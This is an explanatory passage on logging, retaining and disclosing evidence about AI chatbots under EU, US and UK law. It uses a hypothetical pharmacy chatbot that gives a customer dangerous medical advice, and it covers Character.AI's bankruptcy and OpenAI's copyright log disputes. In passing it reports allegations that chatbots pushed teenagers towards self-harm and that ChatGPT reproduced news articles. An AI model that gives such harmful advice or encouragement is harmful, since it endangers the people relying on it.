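The EU AI Act will make some of these records compulsory, but only for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties in Articles 12, 18 and 19 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The later date would apply to the pharmacy's chatbot if it counted as a high-risk medical device.

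Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after release, and supervising its use. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, as aai-institute's *Record Keeping* points out, the Act does not specify which data to record. It does not expressly require hashes of the weights, prompt numbers or experiment groups.

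Article 19 requires the provider to keep these automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the provider's control. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the records of its quality management and certain other documents for ten years after the system goes on the market. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents of the technical documentation, including the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the changes planned in advance, and "relevant changes" made during its lifecycle. The annex does not define "relevant", so a provider might leave out an edit to one line of a prompt. The annex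 also does not require a working copy of each version.

The different retention periods could hinder a slow investigation. Three years after the product answers a customer, the provider must still have the documents describing the product's versions, but may lawfully have deleted the logs linking the answer to one of them. An investigator would then know which versions existed but not which one the customer used.

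Article 21 requires providers to hand over documentation and any logs they control when a regulator makes a reasoned request, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act. If the pharmacy chain's chatbot were high-risk, the chain would normally have these duties as its provider, even though another company trained the model. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The chain could use that agreement to require a version identifier with every response.

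Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant start date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company might therefore dispute whether replacing a model was a significant design change, because that would determine whether it had to keep logs. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly.

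The largest gap concerns general-purpose chatbots, which answer medical questions among others. If such a chatbot is not high-risk, Articles 12, 18 and 19 do not require its provider to record changes to its filters or keep logs of its answers. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document the model, but that documentation does not show which prompt and filters handled a given conversation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by a Brussels think tank, notes that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems can be harder to determine. When the risk class is unclear, it is also unclear whether anyone must keep the evidence.

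Logs can also omit what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people and AI share important work, because many failures come from confused roles or poor oversight. If a pharmacist was supposed to review the chatbot's answers, the log would also have to show whether anyone looked at the answer in question.

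### Why more paperwork can leave worse evidence

A bank that rejects a loan application must be able to explain the decision to an examiner months later. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, studies what happens when AI agents make such decisions and their suppliers keep changing the models. Han uses the term "Verifiability Gap" for the shortfall when a company has kept less evidence than an examiner needs.

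The paper models the loss of reproducibility as a sum over all changes since a decision:

M = Σ μ × (1 − π)

For each change, μ is how much the change matters to the decision. π is 1 if the company preserved the state needed to re-run the decision, and 0 if it did not. As M grows, the company's ability to reproduce the decision stays the same or falls.

In the pharmacy example, the day 5 filter might have a μ of 0.6 and the day 40 model a μ of 0.9 (both values are invented). If engineers kept what they need to run the chatbot without the filter but did not keep the old model, M is 0.6 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If they had kept both, M would be 0 even ten years later. In this model, evidence disappears abruptly when the company or a supplier makes an update without preserving the earlier version. Delay matters only because it allows more of these updates.

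The formula is more useful for thinking about the problem than for measuring it. Han gives no general scale for μ, and adding up separate changes can understate the damage when losing a single layer makes an exact re-run impossible.

Han also demonstrated the problem on real credit data with two versions of a simple statistical model. The old version learned from 5,808 records, and the new one used the same method and thresholds but learned from 7,745. They were almost equally good at ranking 1,937 other applicants by risk, yet they recommended different actions for 23 of them. One applicant, case 2270, scored 0.5580 on the old version and 0.5488 on the new one. The threshold for denial was 0.55, so the old version rejected the application and the new one referred it for review.

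Each version gave the same result in all ten of its runs on case 2270, so the difference between them was not due to chance. The new version's consistency proved nothing about the old decision, and only the preserved old version could reproduce the denial. Han also used the old version to test the stated reasons, changing one fact about the applicant at a time and checking that the score fell below the threshold, as it should if those reasons were accurate. The examiner could have used a version log to identify which version to run, but would still have needed the version itself.

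Han uses a second formula to explain why more compliance paperwork need not help. It treats a company's ability to explain a decision as coverage (the share of the important steps that its records cover) multiplied by faithfulness (how accurately those records reflect what caused the decision). If faithfulness is zero, so is the product, however much the company files. The pharmacy chain could produce hundreds of pages of policies, training certificates and risk assessments, none of which revealed that prompt 12 was in use on day 1. Han argues that adding such paperwork might even make a system harder to audit. The paper did not measure explainability, so these claims remain untested.

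One of Han's experiments shows how little a record of outcomes can reveal. Ten AI agents, each passing its work to others, judged 32 invented financial cases several times. Their intermediate reports differed between runs in all 32 cases, but the final verdict differed in only 25. In the other seven, a log of verdicts alone would not have shown that the recorded reasoning varied.

Han recommends that institutions keep an "evidence bundle" for important decisions, containing the model itself, the exact tool results, the settings, the messages between agents and the thresholds in force. A company that rents its model may be unable to obtain a copy of it. In that case, Han advises running a model on the company's own computers or giving the AI less authority.

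### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Making a log tamper-evident adds little processing time; Nakrani measured tens of microseconds per event. Storage depends on how much the company records. *IMMACULATE* estimates about one kilobyte per token (a word or part of a word) for its detailed record of model scores, and calls the overhead negligible. A million answers of 300 tokens each would take about 300 gigabytes. The sample entry above would need perhaps one kilobyte per answer, or one gigabyte per million, plus a single copy of each prompt, filter and document that the entries point to.

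Staff time and lost flexibility could cost more. Han predicts a "verifiability tax", in which companies give up some speed and scope to preserve evidence, but did not test this. Recording a change need not delay an urgent repair. When the pharmacy's engineers added the day 5 filter, the software could have logged the new rule automatically, and a manager could have added the reason that afternoon.

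Trade secrecy is a much weaker objection to keeping prompts and filter rules than to publishing them, which would let competitors copy them and attackers study them. A company can publish only the hashes and show the contents to a regulator. Under the AI Act, authorities must keep what they obtain through Article 21 confidential. If a prompt is short, an outsider could guess its wording, hash the guess and compare it with the published hash. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, and can reveal the value later to an investigator.

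Privacy is the more serious objection. The list of changes needs little personal data beyond the names of staff, so a company can keep it for years with little risk to anyone. But a record of each answer may include a customer's medicines, her prescription list and the documents that the chatbot looked up for her. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* does not cover confidentiality, and the paper notes that real systems would need access controls and encryption for sensitive details. The copyright litigation involving OpenAI's stored conversations showed the scale of the problem.

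A company can delete old conversations without breaking its version log if it stores the two separately. The log's entries are chained together, so deleting a conversation stored in one of them would break the chain. If the entry instead holds a hash of the conversation combined with a random value, the company can delete the conversation and the random value after a few months, and the chain will still pass every check. The entry would still show which version answered and when, to the second. If the chatbot had also given the customer the random value as a receipt, she could later prove that her saved copy of the conversation was genuine, even after the company had deleted its own.

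## Duties and orders to preserve evidence

A company may delete old prompts and conversations unless a particular law or contract forbids it. A duty to preserve them usually begins when a lawsuit becomes foreseeable or a regulator sends an order. The start date matters a great deal for an AI product because an ordinary update the day before could erase the version later in dispute without breaking any rule.

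### When the duty begins in an American lawsuit

US judges developed the basic duty case by case. A party must keep relevant evidence once it is in a lawsuit or should reasonably expect one, even if no lawyer has written to it yet. Suppose the customer emails the pharmacy chain on day 3 to say she is in hospital after following the chatbot's advice, and asks who will pay. A judge would probably find that the duty began with that email. A complaint on day 2 that the chatbot was "unhelpful" would probably not have been enough to trigger it.

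The duty covers relevant material that the chain holds or controls, such as the customer's conversation, both prompts then in use, the version log and the staff messages about shortening answers. Lawyers usually tell staff to stop deleting this material, an instruction known as a litigation hold. At a company that runs a chatbot, someone must also change any software that deletes conversations automatically, for example after 30 days, because the instruction to staff does not stop it.

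The model is harder to preserve because the developer has it. If the developer is not a likely defendant, a letter asking it to keep the model may not be binding, and the customer may need a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. The duty to preserve evidence also does not require anyone to create records, so a chain that never kept a version log does not breach the duty by lacking one.

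### Rule 37(e), step by step

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs what a US federal court can do when a party to a civil case loses electronic evidence. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) lists three findings that the judge must make first:

1. The party should have kept the information because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable.
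2. The party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it.
3. Nobody can restore or replace it through further discovery.

If the chain's software deleted prompt 12 on day 33, the first two findings would be easy to make, because the duty began on day 3 and nobody paused the deletion. The third might fail because the chatbot sent prompt 12 to the developer with every question, so a copy may survive in the developer's logs. If one does, the judge could do nothing under the rule.

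If no copy survives, the next step depends on why the evidence was lost and whether the loss harmed the other side (lawyers call this harm "prejudice"). The customer is harmed if she can no longer show that the chain's own instructions encouraged the dangerous answer. The judge may then order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", as quoted in Taft's *The Purpose of Proposed Rule 37(e)*. For example, the judge might let her tell the jury about the deletion, or stop the chain from arguing that the prompt was harmless.

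Harsher measures require proof that the chain acted with "intent to deprive" her of the evidence, and even gross carelessness is not enough. If a manager wrote on day 10, "Delete prompt 12 before her lawyer asks for it", the judge could presume that the prompt was unfavourable to the chain, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or enter judgment for the customer.

Before the current rule took effect in December 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse presumption against a party that had negligently lost evidence. Allman (2020) quotes the view that requiring intent instead was the amendment's biggest change for electronic evidence. The drafters explained in their note, which the e-Discovery Team reproduces, that courts had applied such different standards that companies were spending too much on keeping data for fear of severe sanctions.

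That compromise works better for email than for AI products. AI companies routinely replace versions for ordinary reasons, so a company that deletes a harmful version can nearly always give such a reason. An opponent would have to look for a departure from the company's usual practice. If the chain normally keeps old prompts for a year but deleted prompt 12 within a week, the difference would suggest that the deletion wasn't routine.

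*Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, explains that a judge may infer intent if a party knew of a separate record-keeping law and usually obeyed it, but broke it by losing the evidence. If that law exists to protect people like the claimant, breaking it may also help show that her lawsuit was foreseeable.

Rule 37(e) applies only to lawsuits in federal court. Destroying records to obstruct a federal agency's investigation is a crime under section 1519 of the US criminal code, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors must likewise prove intent.

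### Retention orders under the EU's Digital Services Act

A regulator can avoid arguments about when a duty began by ordering the company to preserve evidence. Under Article 72 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission can require a very large online platform or search engine (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to keep the documents the Commission considers necessary to assess its compliance. If the company disobeys intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover.

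The European Commission can order a company to preserve evidence before opening a formal investigation. It had not opened one into sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok when it told X to keep all Grok documents until the end of 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. The Commission can therefore act within days of a scandal, while the version of the product involved may still exist.

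An order that covers only existing documents would miss much of the evidence about a changing product. If the Commission could order the pharmacy chain on day 10 to keep the documents it then held, and did so, the chain could still discard later test results and messages behind the new model of day 40. Those records might show that staff knew what was wrong with the old model, or that the new one failed the same tests. An order that covers future design changes requires the company to keep the record of each change as it happens.

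Article 72 refers to "documents", and a company could argue that a working copy of a model is not one. It might then keep every memo about a version but delete the version itself. The Commission can also order access to a platform's databases and algorithms, which gives it grounds to demand more than documents, but a careful order would list the weights, prompts, filters and settings by name. Even with a retention order in place, the Commission must request the documents or inspect the company to read them.

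A pharmacy chatbot is unlikely to reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. For smaller services, preserving evidence depends on national authorities or other laws.

### Ofcom's powers to demand information and tests

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Section 100 lets it demand information from the companies it regulates, including information they must first generate. It can also require a company to run a test or demonstration while Ofcom's staff watch remotely. It can interview a company's staff and appoint an outside expert to report on the company. A person who destroys or alters information Ofcom has demanded, in order to keep it from Ofcom, commits an offence.

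In February 2026, Ofcom sent Meta, WhatsApp, TikTok and X notices seeking data on user activity, harmful content and moderation going back to January 2024. The companies challenged the notices in the High Court in London and lost on 30 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026), X had described its notice as the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and put the cost at millions of pounds. Meta responded that gathering information on this scale went beyond what was necessary or proportionate.

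The High Court held that Ofcom can gather information for future regulatory decisions without first naming an investigation or a proposed rule. Koopman (2026), in *Tech giants face tougher Ofcom demands after High Court ruling*, reports that the court also rejected the tech companies' objection about cost because they had not shown what resources Ofcom's notices would take beyond those needed for their existing obligations. This reasoning would make it hard for an AI company to object to the cost of producing a version log that another law already requires.

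The ruling lets Ofcom ask early on about a product's past, before the company knows which version will matter. But Ofcom could order a test of an earlier version only if the company still had a snapshot of it. The Act mainly covers social media, search engines and pornography services, so a pharmacy's own chatbot may fall outside it.

### Disclosure and presumed defects under the Product Liability Directive

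People harmed by a product in the EU have traditionally had to prove that it was defective, often without seeing how it worked. Where the new Product Liability Directive applies, Article 9 lets them ask a court for the maker's evidence. The pharmacy's customer would first present enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as her screenshot and hospital records. The court would then order the chain to disclose the relevant evidence "at its disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees a prompt, and can require the chain to present the evidence in a form she can understand rather than as raw numerical data.

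If the chain fails to disclose the evidence it must, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the chatbot was defective, but the chain can try to rebut that presumption. The customer must still prove her injury and that the defect caused it, though the court presumes causation if the injury is typical of that kind of defect. Article 10 helps her much more than Rule 37(e) does because she does not need to prove that the chain meant to deprive her of the evidence.

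Its weak point is the phrase "at its disposal". If the chain deleted prompt 12 before the customer complained, it could argue that it has withheld nothing, and the Directive contains no general duty to keep evidence. The customer would then have two other ways to establish a defect. First, the court must presume one if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such harm. The Directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the means to log its operation as the law requires. Second, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, she need only show that a defect is likely. Courts have not yet decided how either applies to a chatbot whose maker has replaced it.

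### Fixing the product without destroying the evidence

The chain should fix the chatbot as soon as it knows about the dangerous answer. But if engineers overwrite the prompt and the developer deletes the model, nobody may ever find out how many people got the same advice, or why.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act addresses the conflict between correcting a high-risk system and preserving evidence. The provider must report a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health, within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. Under paragraph 6, the provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

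Under this restriction, the provider must inform the authorities before changing the system but does not need their permission or a reply. The chain could send a message at 9:00 and change the chatbot at 9:01. The restriction also covers only investigations that alter the system, so a company might argue that an urgent repair is corrective action and falls outside it. That reading would defeat much of the restriction's purpose, since a repair can destroy evidence as thoroughly as an investigation can. Most importantly, the restriction does not require the company to keep a copy of the system before changing it.

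If the pharmacy's chatbot were high-risk as a medical device, the chain would report the customer's injury under the EU's medical device rules instead. Article 89 of those rules contains almost the same restriction.

### Snapshot-then-fix on the pharmacy's chatbot

Engineers can copy software exactly, unlike a crashed car or a contaminated batch of pills, and take the original out of service the same day. A company can therefore save a copy before making the repair. The pharmacy's engineers have the new filter ready on the morning of day 5. The times below are rough estimates for a well-organised company.

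| What to copy | Who has it | Time needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts 11 and 12, filter rules, settings, experiment groups | The chain | Minutes | Staff save only the standard prompt |
| The drug database as the chatbot used it | The chain or the publisher | Under an hour | The publisher has already corrected it |
| Model weights | The developer | None, if the developer keeps its existing file | The developer retires the model and deletes it |
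| The developer's own filters and the software that runs the model | The developer | Hours | The chain does not know what they contain |
| The version log and conversations since day 1 | The chain | Under an hour | Automatic deletion continues |

The engineers can switch the filter on at once, because it overwrites nothing, then note the exact time and copy the rest afterwards. They need to make the copies first only when a repair destroys something, such as editing the prompt in place or loading a corrected database over the old one. If such a repair were urgent, the chain could switch the chatbot off for the half hour it takes to make the copies.

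Copying the model need not cause a delay either. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about one terabyte, which takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte per second. The developer needs only one copy of the weights, however many of its business customers receive complaints. On day 5, the chain needs a written promise that the developer will not delete the model when replacing it on day 40.

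An investigator has little reason to trust evidence that only the suspect controls. But model weights are valuable, and a regulator that collected them from many developers would attract thieves. The developer could instead keep the weights and deposit their hash with the regulator, who could use it to check later that the weights hadn't changed. The product's prompts, database and logs are smaller and less valuable, so an independent custodian could hold them.

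A snapshot taken on day 5 cannot recreate the state of the prescription service that timed out on day 1. If the developer quietly changed how it ran the model on day 3, the snapshot will capture the changed service. A company can reduce this problem by taking a snapshot at every release, before anyone has complained. It would then only have to mark the right copy and make sure nobody deletes it.

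A company's lawyers may object that snapshots give its opponents evidence, and that Rule 37(e) does not punish the innocent loss of a version before a lawsuit is foreseeable. Companies therefore have an incentive to keep few snapshots. But a snapshot can also help the defence. If engineers asked the old version the customer's question 10,000 times and it never gave the dangerous answer, the chain would have good reason to question whether her screenshot was genuine.

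### Users who want their conversations deleted

Preserving conversations can conflict with the wishes of the people who wrote them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can often require a company to erase their personal data. Article 17 makes an exception for data necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The chain could therefore refuse to erase some conversations about medicines, but only those necessary for such claims.

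Suppose customers had 40,000 conversations with the chatbot between day 1 and day 5, and a search finds 600 that mention two medicines. To check how much the search missed, the chain could have someone read a random 1,000 of the other 39,400. If none of them is relevant, the chain can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the 39,400, or roughly 118 conversations, are relevant. It could then keep the 600 and honour deletion requests for the rest. It could also remove names from the 600, restrict access to them and delete them when the case ends.

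Courts sometimes issue broad preservation orders. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep all its output logs, and OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order ignored its users' privacy choices.

### When the company fails: Character.AI

A duty to preserve evidence does little good if the company that owes it ceases to exist. Character.AI, which let users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Earlier in the year it settled several lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. Writing for Oregon's justice department, Duncan (2026) reports in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* that the company's assets include its models and the chats from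 more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

The public dispute has been mainly about privacy. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's draft sale contract contained none of them. The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for an ombudsman to advise the court on the sale of user data. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the office called the company's privacy policy ambiguous and quoted a chatbot assuring users that it would not share their conversations without permission. The genetic testing company 23andMe was in a clearer position when it went bankrupt. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court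 for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that every version of its privacy statement since 2007 had warned customers that the company might sell their data.

The same chats and models are also evidence. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI used children's personal disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. According to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of the source of each model's training data and the consents that applied. Those records could help prove or disprove the allegation. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until someone has reviewed them, but concedes that the assets may lose value in the meantime.

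The buyer will have little reason of its own to preserve old evidence. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, explains that the contract signed on 16 November requires a court order finding that the buyer is not liable for users' interactions with the chatbots before the sale, and that Character.AI's promises about consent and age checks expire when the sale closes. The contract also rules out any court-imposed duties that the buyer has not accepted. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had been formed one day before Character.AI put it forward. Investigators will at least know whom to ask for evidence, because the judge made the company reveal that an investment firm called Octave Advisors was behind the bidder, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

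Some remedies that would protect users would also destroy evidence. On 20 November the states asked the judge to exclude sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. They cited earlier cases in which the FTC made companies destroy such models, including one built on data from children who used the weight-loss app Kurbo. If a judge ordered Character.AI to destroy a model before anyone preserved a copy, nobody could later test how it had treated teenagers. The judge could instead have an independent custodian keep a sealed copy, closed to the buyer and available only by court order, and use proceeds from the sale to pay the custodian.

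Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney had won a licence to some of its technology for $20 million. The judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026. Adult users' chats will move to the buyer, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. The chats most relevant to claims about harm to children would therefore stay with a bankrupt company that has sold its platform. Character.AI did not say in the announcement who would keep them or for how long.

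## Stored conversations as evidence: the OpenAI copyright litigation

OpenAI has preserved tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations. Since 2024, news publishers have argued with the company about how many it must hand over and what the deleted ones would have shown.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train their models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated passages to users. Other news organisations and a group of authors also sued, and a federal court in Manhattan handles the cases together. The Times attached examples of copying that it had obtained with its own prompts. To find out how often ordinary users received copied text, the publishers needed OpenAI's output logs, each of which is a whole conversation.

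The answer may differ between versions. In its brief against the author plaintiffs, OpenAI (2026) lists seven models at issue, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and describes a filter it built to catch copied text.

### From 120 million conversations to 20 million

In January 2024 The Times asked OpenAI in writing to preserve ChatGPT's output, according to News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' joint motion for sanctions. A year later OpenAI was still deleting conversations, so the publishers asked the court to order it to preserve them. OpenAI replied that it had no existing technology for keeping only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' content.

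On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to keep, from then on, all output logs it would otherwise delete. Her order in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the litigation, left the order in force in June (Law360, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders*, 2025). The two sides agreed to end it that October.

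The order came too late to preserve much of the evidence. The publishers wanted conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, but OpenAI normally keeps deleted conversations for only 30 days. A chat deleted in November 2024 would have been gone months before Wang ruled.

The publishers first requested 120 million conversations, or 5 million for each of the 24 months. OpenAI objected to the technical burden and offered 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough", according to the law firm Jones Walker. The publishers accepted that number but reserved the right to ask for more. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million by keyword and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works.

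A keyword search for "New York Times" would miss a conversation in which ChatGPT repeated three paragraphs of an article without naming the newspaper. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

### The users' privacy

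In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the publishers and their expert had expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, to contain relevant material. The other 19.99 million or so belonged to people who were not parties to the case and had not agreed to let newspaper lawyers read what they wrote.

Removing names from chat logs does not reliably protect users' privacy. In its objection to Judge Stein, OpenAI (2025) cited an article by the legal scholar Paul Ohm on the "surprising failure of anonymization". The pharmacy's customer might have mentioned her two medicines, her job at a small-town fire station and the time she felt ill. A colleague could recognise her from those details even without her name.

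The preservation order raised a stronger privacy objection than the sample because it overrode choices users had already made. OpenAI argued that people own their conversations, and that the publishers wanted the company to disregard users' deletions for "tactical leverage in a commercial dispute". The order also affected far more people than the sample, since it covered every conversation OpenAI would otherwise have deleted.

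The publishers called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" in a November 2025 letter (News Plaintiffs, 2025). They had agreed with OpenAI that it would remove identifying details and that only The Times's lawyers and expert analysts would see the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Wang held that OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was still at risk despite those protections. Users have little law to rely on, and Kriger, a former FTC privacy lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that "the law is so, so weak in this area".

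The court could have exposed fewer conversations. To calculate how often ChatGPT copied articles, the publishers needed to count the unrelated conversations but not read them. A neutral expert could have run both sides' search programs on OpenAI's computers and released only the matches. But OpenAI's defence made the unrelated conversations relevant too. OpenAI argues that people do not use ChatGPT to get copies of old articles, and testing that claim requires knowing what people do use it for.

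Strong privacy protection can also ruin the evidence. On 15 December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample, in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, an average of 950 per conversation, or 200 for each of the sample's 95 million answers. At a hearing in January, Wang said the redactions had made the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the main period for gathering evidence ended. The publishers say it still hides some of their names and web addresses, which are obvious terms to search for.

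### Project Giraffe and the logs from before the filter

In *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit*, Moreno (2026) reports that the publishers describe Project Giraffe as OpenAI's internal effort to identify and block copied text. They trace the work to May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's launch. Much of their account is redacted, including what OpenAI did with the filter after The Times sued.

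OpenAI has described the filter in its brief against the authors. Staff ran tests to find passages in the training data that the models were especially likely to repeat, then put those passages in a compact index called a Bloom filter. Software compared each answer with this index while the model was producing it, because checking every answer against trillions of words of training data would have been too slow.

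A very small Bloom filter could be a row of ten switches that all start off. Hash functions, like those that protect a version log, give each passage two positions in the row. Adding one passage to the index turns on switches 2 and 7, and adding another turns on 4 and 9. If the model writes a passage with positions 2 and 5, that passage cannot be in the index, because switch 5 is off. A passage with positions 4 and 7 that was never added would cause a false alarm, because the other two passages turned on both switches. A real filter has far more switches, which makes false alarms less common. It catches every exact copy of an indexed passage but is not designed to catch passages outside the index.

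Once such a filter is running, the logs no longer show how often the model would have copied text without it. The filter blocks the passages that the model was most likely to repeat, so the conversations users received contain fewer copies. Logs from before the filter show how the model behaved without it, and they may also contain copies for which OpenAI still owes compensation. If OpenAI recorded each time the filter blocked a passage, those records would also help, because they would show what the model was still generating.

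On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two "reservoirs" of 78 million and 10 million conversations, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. All of them predate the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say Project Giraffe staff had gathered the 78 million by June 2023. If OpenAI's sample of 20 million conversations is spread evenly over its 24 months, about 5.8 million of those conversations date from December 2022 to June 2023, and the larger reservoir would hold about 13 times as many from that period.

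OpenAI had resisted handing over the reservoirs. In an earlier filing that the publishers quote, it said that they came from "the same universe of conversation data" as the sample and contained only what OpenAI had logged there. Even if that is true, it does not make the reservoirs redundant. Two sets of conversations from the same store can contain very different numbers of conversations from a given month. A copy made in 2023 might also contain conversations that users deleted before OpenAI drew the sample in 2025.

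OpenAI's better argument was that the reservoirs are "non-representative". Its staff assembled them for their own tests, so a rate calculated from them describes ChatGPT's users in general only if the staff chose the conversations roughly at random. In May 2026 OpenAI added that the publishers had been able to inspect the larger reservoir since April 2025. The publishers replied that this made no sense, given how long OpenAI had fought against producing it.

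The counts published so far do not show that copying was more common before the filter. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its September brief against the publishers, reports that its expert found 24 word-for-word copies of their articles in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. It also says the two sides' experts identified 68 alleged copies across 108 million conversations. The sample and the two reservoirs total exactly 108 million, which suggests the experts searched all three. Even if all 68 copies came from the reservoirs, the rate there would be about 0.8 per million, lower than in the sample.

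That comparison is rough. The experts used different search methods, and the publishers say the reservoirs contain no conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages, another way it can pick up an article's wording. OpenAI's brief does not break down its count by model or into periods before and after the filter began. The rate might have been just as low before the filter, so the low overall rate is weak support for OpenAI's claim in the authors' case that its safeguards are "highly effective".

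### How many conversations are enough

Suppose ChatGPT copies an article once in every million conversations. If 20 million logs are spread evenly over 24 months, each month has about 833,000, and an investigator should expect to find 0.83 copies in it. The chance of finding none that month is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^833,000, or about 43%. With 120 million logs, the investigator would have 5 million a month, expect five copies and have less than a 1% chance of finding none.

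| | 20 million logs | 120 million logs |
|---|---|---|
| **Version in service for one month** | | |
| Conversations in the sample | 833,000 | 5 million |
| Expected copies | 0.83 | 5 |
| Chance of finding none | 43% | 0.7% |
| Highest rate still plausible if there are none | 3.6 per million | 0.6 per million |
| **Version in service for three days** | | |
| Conversations in the sample | 83,000 | 500,000 |
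| Expected copies | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Chance of finding none | 92% | 61% |
| Highest rate still plausible if there are none | 36 per million | 6 per million |

The highest plausible rates come from the rule of thumb that if a random sample contains no cases, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below three divided by the sample size. The rule also applies to a test that OpenAI's expert ran outside the logs. He asked the models about 710 of the publishers' articles and found no copying in over 68,000 answers. For prompts of that kind, the result rules out rates above about 44 per million, but the test could easily miss a rate of one per million.

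For the two years as a whole, 20 million conversations are enough for a fairly good estimate. If the 24 copies came from a random sample and the search missed none, the true rate probably lies between 0.8 and 1.8 per million. The publishers had expected a much higher rate, but they were predicting relevant material of all kinds, and the 24 are only word-for-word copies. Most of the copied text was probably short, since the longest word-for-word passages the brief mentions from the publishers' articles ran to 29 and 43 words. Even at a rate of 1.2 per million, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copies.

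The overall rate may not match the rate for any version that people used. Suppose 4 million of the sampled conversations came from before the filter and contained 20 of the 24 copies, while the other 16 million contained four. The rate would be 5 per million before the filter and 0.25 per million after it, compared with 1.2 per million overall. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's published total doesn't rule them out. A court that required proof for each version, as the High Court did in Getty's case against Stability AI, would need the separate figures.

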